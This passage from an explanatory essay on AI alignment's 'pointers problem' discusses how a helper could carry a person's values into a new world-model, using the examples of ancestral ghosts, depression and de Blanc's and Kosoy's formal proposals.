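The total remainder is the information the latent carries about both observables, minus the information they share, plus any shared information the latent leaves unexplained. If the latent mediates exactly, the last term is zero, and in the Gaussian case the smallest possible remainder on each side is ½ log₂(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the observables. This minimum is 0.42 bits at a correlation of 0.8 and approaches half a bit as the correlation approaches 1. At exactly 1, the observables are identical and the minimum is zero.

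Bob can reduce the remainder by accepting a latent that doesn't quite mediate. At a correlation of 0.8, the observables share 0.74 bits, and leaving 0.05 bits unexplained lowers the remainder to 0.26 bits. But no latent gets both errors below about 0.16 bits at that correlation, and the limit rises towards 0.21 as the correlation approaches 1. Measurements like these therefore can't reach the 0.01 bits that kept Alice's expected loss to 5,000. Both errors can be far smaller when the observables are discrete, as with two copies of a novel, where the latent is the text. The post's author suspects this is partly why minds and other systems rely on discrete codes, such as language and the genetic code.

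Half a bit of uncertainty about a latent can still be nearly harmless. The post considers two equally long runs of rolls of a biased die. Adding the second run to the first doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimated bias, which removes half a bit of uncertainty however long the runs are. But with longer runs, that half bit concerns finer differences in the bias, since a thousand times as many rolls make the estimate about 30 times as precise. If Alice's loss grows smoothly with the error in the bias, the half bit matters much less after longer runs.

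Errors in a latent need not fall evenly on an observable's features. The series' *Introduction* previews a result that, for Gaussian observables with several features, the best approximate latent keeps the strongly correlated features and drops the weakly correlated ones entirely. The July post adds that shared concepts should therefore lose features one at a time instead of gradually blurring. If two cameras film Alice's dog, for example, its size and position will show up clearly in both. A slight limp that is hard to see from one camera could drop out of the latent and add very little to the error in bits, though Alice may care most about the limp.

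## Valued things that turn out not to exist as conceived

So far, everything Alice cared about existed, even when Bob had trouble finding it, but people also care about things that don't exist or that turn out to be quite unlike what they imagined. Bob has been looking for g, a function of his own variables that corresponds to Alice's latent. If her latent has no counterpart in the world, he won't find g however much data he has, and it becomes unclear what serving her would mean.

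### Ancestral ghosts

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* asks what an AI should do when a person wants ghosts to be happy but ghosts don't exist. Demski's follow-up replies that this case is easy, because no ghosts are unhappy and the AI can move on to the person's other concerns.

Demski therefore makes the example harder. Suppose Alice and almost everyone she knows try to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy, and she explains in terms of ghosts why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Bob might still have little difficulty, because Alice may be able to say which of two ghostless worlds is better, even if she always mentions ghosts when she explains her values to a stranger. If so, her evaluation already covers the real world.

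In the hardest version, Alice would be lost without the ghosts. She would eventually find something to believe and something to do, but she doesn't now trust that these reactions would be good ones. Demski lists three ways she might revise her values:

- She could drop the explanations and keep the values as intact as possible, so that she still thinks lying is bad and still doesn't murder her relatives.
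- She could drop every value that she used to explain by ghosts. She would still enjoy physical pleasure, beauty and dancing (if it wasn't ceremonial), but she would no longer care much about truth, life, family or diligence.
- She could keep some of these values and drop others, for example by asking which ones she would have acquired anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had warped.

The three revisions lead to different advice. If a cousin offers Alice a share of an inheritance for lying about a will, she should refuse under the first revision and has little reason to refuse under the second. Under the third, the advice depends on whether she would have come to value honesty without the ghosts. Bob may be able to predict how she would react if he told her the news tonight. But she wouldn't want him to treat that reaction as her true values, because she thinks the question needs more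 wisdom than she has.

A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that the AI should do whatever would make ghosts happy if they were real. Another noted that a person can want any ghosts that exist to be happy while believing that none do. Acting as if ghosts were real is reasonable when someone's concern for them is conditional, or when the person would keep believing in them whatever the evidence. It doesn't help Alice, whose reasons for being honest depend on ghosts being real.

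Something similar could happen to concepts that nearly everyone relies on. A third commenter mentioned the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who argues that conscious experience, as people ordinarily conceive of it, doesn't exist either. If he is right, much of ethics may need the kind of revision that Alice faces.

### A match that Alice would reject

One might expect the theorems about natural latents to fail visibly when a latent refers to nothing. They don't always.

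Suppose Alice believes that each farm in her valley has an 80 per cent chance of a good harvest when the ancestors are content and a 20 per cent chance when they are angry, and that they are content in half of all years. Bob gives the same figures for wet and dry years. Let X₁ be the harvests on the many farms north of the river and X₂ the harvests on the many farms south of it. Alice and Bob then assign the same joint distribution to X₁ and X₂. Either group is enough to tell a good year from a bad one, and nothing but the kind of year connects the two groups. Both latents are therefore natural to a very good approximation, and Alice's "content" corresponds to Bob's "wet".

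Alice cares about how her ancestors feel. The best match for this latent in Bob's model is the weather, which carries the same distinctions. But if Bob digs irrigation channels, Alice won't think he has pleased her ancestors.

### Depression

Depression clearly exists, but it may not be what Alice thinks it is. She may think of her brother's depression as a single hidden condition that causes his insomnia, fatigue and trouble concentrating. According to *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research*, these symptoms cluster because they trigger each other, not because they share an origin. Insomnia may cause fatigue, for instance, which can then make it hard to concentrate. On this *network* view, the depression consists of the causal links among the symptoms.

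Data on which symptoms occur together may be unable to settle the matter. Imagine a study with these results:

| | Fatigue | No fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 40% | 10% |
| No insomnia | 10% | 40% |

Perhaps insomnia causes fatigue, raising its probability from 20 to 80 per cent. Or perhaps half the people have a hidden condition, and each symptom occurs in about 89 per cent of those who have it and 11 per cent of those who don't. The same table would also result if the two symptoms were common but unrelated, and people with exactly one of them were a quarter as likely as everyone else to take part in the study.

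*Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) shows that for a broad class of models with any number of yes-or-no symptoms, explanations by mutual influence, by hidden causes and by selection are statistically indistinguishable. In the simplest case, where every symptom influences every other equally, the proof implies a way to construct a "hidden cause" from the symptoms. One draws a random number from a bell curve whose centre moves up by the same step for each symptom present. Given that number, the symptoms are independent. So a latent can satisfy the mediation condition perfectly even though it is only a symptom count with noise added. If the symptoms influence each other to different degrees, the equivalent model may need several such latents, where Alice has only one.

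The explanations differ about the effect of an intervention. A pill that cured everyone's insomnia would reduce fatigue from 50 to 20 per cent if insomnia causes fatigue in the way described, but would leave it at 50 per cent if a hidden condition causes both. Bob therefore can't just adopt Alice's model, since he might spend years looking for a drug to treat a condition her brother doesn't have. He also shouldn't try to convince her that the depression is gone. Demski warns that this is a typical mistake when trying to influence a variable one doesn't share.

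A symptom count may be a fairly good translation. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* reports that, in a wide range of latent-variable models, people with higher total scores tend to have higher values of the latent. It adds that the statistical assumptions don't include the claim that the latent causes the item scores. The standard American diagnosis of major depression also counts symptoms, requiring at least five of nine, including depressed mood or loss of interest. There are 227 combinations that qualify, and two people who qualify may share only one symptom.

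But Alice may not want a low symptom count for her brother. If he has six symptoms, one treatment might relieve two of them without changing how easily the symptoms trigger each other. He would no longer qualify for the diagnosis, but he would soon relapse. Another treatment might weaken the links between symptoms but leave him with all six for now. Alice never had to choose between these outcomes, because she thought curing the hidden condition would achieve both. *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology* defends a view closer to hers, arguing that researchers who study how an attribute's components are related should not reduce the whole attribute to those relations. Even if psychologists settled that dispute, Bob would still have to find out which treatment Alice would want.

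### Matching the behaviour of two models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an early method for carrying a goal from an old model to a new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then gets a sensor reading, with probabilities that depend on the new state. Tˣ is the table of transition probabilities for an action x, and A is the table of sensor probabilities, with 0 marking the old model and 1 the new one.

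The method looks for two maps. The first, φ, gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The second, which de Blanc calls φ⁻¹ even though it need not be a true inverse, goes the other way. The maps should let either model simulate the other. If one translates a new state into old terms, predicts the effect of an action with the old model and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. In symbols, the aim is

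φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ,  φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ,  A₀φ ≈ A₁,  A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence and picks the maps with the smallest total. The worth of a new state is then the average worth of the old states it maps to.

In the paper's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best maps found from the new corridor to the old one send each end to the matching end. They send the middle position to the old second and third positions with a probability of about one half each. So the agent still wants to be at the right-hand end, as one would hope. If it had wanted to stand in the old third position, the new fourth position would be worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

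The paper describes its method as ad hoc, limited to this class of models and intractable for large ones. Even with the corridor, the search reached different answers from different starting points, and the published maps are the best of ten runs. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, an assumption that fits one agent changing its mind better than it fits Alice and Bob.

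De Blanc's criterion also selects the best-fitting pair of maps even when that fit is poor. Suppose that in Alice's old model, the ancestors are content with probability 0.9 if she makes offerings and 0.1 if she doesn't. In the new model, half of all years are wet whatever she does. Her only sensor reading is her own harvest, with the same probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent as before. The criterion then maps "wet" to "content" and "dry" to "angry" with certainty, because this makes the harvests match and no other choice of φ makes the transitions match better. Alice would end up wanting rain. The total mismatch isn't zero, since offerings no longer have any effect. A large mismatch could serve as a warning, but de Blanc gives no threshold for it.

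Another account, *technical model refinement formalism*, requires a map from only some of the new model's environments onto the old ones. It counts the new model as a refinement if, under that map, it does at least as well as the old one. Environments outside the map have no old counterpart, so the account at least allows for cases where nothing carries over from the old model.

### Error messages and personal standards

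Wentworth's translation method would likewise return an error in such cases, and he used ghosts as a clear example. He expects these cases to be fairly rare in practice if natural abstractions work as he thinks they do. But Bob would learn from the error only that he was stuck, not what to do next.

Deciding when to report an error is also difficult. For depression, the correspondence is good in typical cases and poor in unusual ones, so someone has to decide how poor it must be to count as an error. A test that measured only how well the variables fit would report no error for the ancestors, because "wet" matches "content" almost perfectly.

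Demski's standard, which relies on Alice's own model, does better here because it requires Bob's estimates to track the truth *robustly*. Alice may accept rain as a sign of the ancestors' contentment in ordinary years, but she would deny that irrigation pleases them. So by her standards, Bob's variable stops tracking the ancestors as soon as he acts on it.

Alice can use the same standard to decide when to defer to Bob. Suppose she thinks that she can tell whether her brother is depressed 80 per cent of the time and that Bob can 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors. If she starts out undecided and they disagree, the odds are 19 to 4 in Bob's favour, so she should be about 83 per cent confident that he is right. She doesn't need to understand his model of the symptoms to reach this conclusion.

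Demski argues that Bob therefore needs to learn Alice's prior as well as her utility. If Bob believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and Alice doesn't trust that belief, he can make plans that she has good reason to reject, even though he knows her utility perfectly. If she would trust his model after seeing the evidence for it, updating her prior on that evidence would lead to his model, so he loses nothing by starting from her prior.

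The example of the ancestors shows how this might work. Say Alice begins 90 per cent sure that they affect the harvest as she describes, and that she has made offerings in each of 40 years and had 20 good harvests. Under her model, the probability of a good harvest after an offering is 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under Bob's. Without imposing his own view, Bob can start from her prior and should conclude that there is only about a 5 per cent chance that she is right.

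When Demski proposed something like this earlier, many readers objected because people's actual beliefs are often muddled and nobody wants a powerful system to act on them. Demski answers that the prior should be the one people would endorse on reflection, not the one a researcher could extract from their behaviour or their brains. That seems right, but it makes the prior about as hard to find as the values. It also means Alice's standards determine whether to keep a variable at all. On reflection, she might tell Bob to forget about "depression" and attend to her brother's sleep, mood and energy.

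### A fixed model with gaps

In a review of Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposed a way to avoid the crisis by preparing for it. Her proposal starts with a simple *ontological model* that contains only the states Alice's evaluation refers to and a reward for each, such as 1 for "well" and 0 for "depressed". This model never changes, but it is deliberately imprecise about how the world works. It might allow any probability between 5 and 50 per cent that an untreated person recovers within a month.

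AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) illustrates this kind of vagueness with a sequence of bits. A learner may have useful hypotheses about the even-numbered bits and none about the odd ones. It will be wrong if it assumes that half the odd bits are ones when only a third are. A hypothesis that allows any probabilities for the odd bits can't be wrong about them and can still be right about the even ones.

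Each hypothesis about the world is then a more detailed model and a map ι from its states to the states of the ontological model. A detailed state s has the reward r(ι(s)). The network hypothesis has 512 states, one for each combination of nine symptoms, and its map labels each state "well" or "depressed". The map must satisfy the limits in the ontological model, so from any state labelled "depressed", the chance of reaching a state labelled "well" within a month must be between 5 and 50 per cent. The hidden-cause hypothesis has different states and its own map, so Alice's reward is defined under both hypotheses even if she is unsure which is true.

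De Blanc computes a map after the agent has changed its mind, whereas Kosoy builds one into every hypothesis from the start. In Kosoy's approach, two hypotheses can therefore make the same predictions and differ only in whether a person with four symptoms counts as depressed, so no observation could decide between them. Kosoy leaves open what can be guaranteed about learning in such cases.

Kosoy had studied a related difficulty in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. An agent can't learn how to get a reward that depends on a difference no experiment could detect. Kosoy contrasts a donor who values the lives of people in Africa, whose well-being can be measured, with someone who values the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster that has no effect on anything. Kosoy proposes defining states by the observable results of acting in them and attaching rewards only to those states.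 Such rewards make sense in every ontology, and each can be estimated by some experiment that is right on average. But if Alice's mother's copy of the novel were swapped for a perfect replica and no trace of the swap remained anywhere, the two copies would have to be worth the same under this proposal, and Alice would surely disagree.

Ghosts are a problem for the fixed model too. Suppose its only states are "content" and "angry", and it requires the ancestors to be usually content with offerings and usually angry without them. A hypothesis in which only rain matters can't meet this requirement under any map, so Alice could never come to believe it. Kosoy wants the model to be loose enough to avoid such dogmas. But even in a looser model, the rain hypothesis has to map every year to "content" or "angry", although it contains no ghosts to be either. One could add a third state for worlds without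 ancestral ghosts, but its reward would have to be set in advance, and Alice doesn't know what it should be.

Kosoy agrees with Demski that a helper should use the person's prior, but notes that if Alice already acts almost optimally by her own prior, it isn't obvious how Bob, her helper, could do better with the same one. Kosoy answers that Bob has different observations and actions from Alice's. These can include access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets him consider more hypotheses than she can.

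### Evaluations that Alice hasn't formed

All of these methods carry an evaluation over to a new model, so they assume that the person has one. Alice may have no complete ranking even of familiar things. She may think it best for her brother to be healthy and rich, and worst for him to be ill and poor, but have no view on whether "healthy and poor" is better than "ill and rich". That isn't the same as being indifferent. If she were indifferent, adding a small sum of money to either option would make her prefer it, but she may still have no preference after the addition.

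Wentworth agrees that people's values are probably only a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared. He points out that a partial order can be represented as a set of complete rankings, where Alice prefers one world to another if it ranks higher in every one. The inputs to those rankings are still latents in her model, so the pointers problem remains. In the brother's case, two of the original 24 rankings fit her preferences. More evidence can't help Bob choose between them, because nothing about Alice favours either.

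Another participant in that discussion doubted that there is a unique set of human values to find, even an incomplete one, and compared the problem to choosing a fraction for pi. No fraction is the "true" one. 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more accurate, so the choice depends on what one needs it for. Similarly, one can model a person in many ways and get somewhat different values from each. Wentworth replied that one can also model a robot in many ways, yet "the utility function I hard-coded into the robot" refers to one definite thing. But it does so because a programmer put the function there. Nobody did that for Alice, so the analogy doesn't show that "Alice's values" is equally definite.

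De Blanc raises a related case, in which only some of a model's states have utilities and the agent has to generalise to the rest. Sometimes Alice's existing values are enough to do this. Her concern about pain, for example, already covers a new disease that causes severe pain, even if she has never heard of it. But suppose a hospital could freeze her brother for a century and then revive him in good health. Her evaluation depends on whether he is healthy or ill, and while he is frozen he doesn't seem to be either. She may have no rule for judging how bad it would be for him to be frozen.

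In cases like the new disease, Alice's evaluation is *unknown* to Bob, and perhaps to her, but it follows from what is already true of her. In cases like the freezing, it may be *unformed*, so that several answers fit everything true of her now. Bob can discover an unknown evaluation, but if it is unformed, his questions may help to create it. Some philosophers think that people partly make their own values when they commit themselves in a hard choice. The two cases are difficult to tell apart from outside. If Alice's answer changes with the order of the questions, that suggests she has no settled view, but she could also have one and report it badly.

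Alice's values in a world without ghosts could be either unknown or unformed. They are unknown if any careful reflection she would endorse would lead her to the same revision. They are unformed if equally careful reflection could lead her to different revisions, depending on which friend she talked to first.

This affects how Bob should use probabilities. Suppose a new road would be worth 2 to Alice but would destroy her family's graves, which are worth 10 to her under the first revision and nothing under the second. If her answer is settled but unknown, and Bob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is the first, the expected loss is 1, which is less than the road is worth to her, so he should support it. If her answer is unformed, the 10 per cent is only a prediction of where she will end up, and he could lower it by breaking the news about the ghosts differently. He then has reason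 to leave the graves alone until she has made up her mind, unless the road is needed urgently, for example to get her brother to a hospital.
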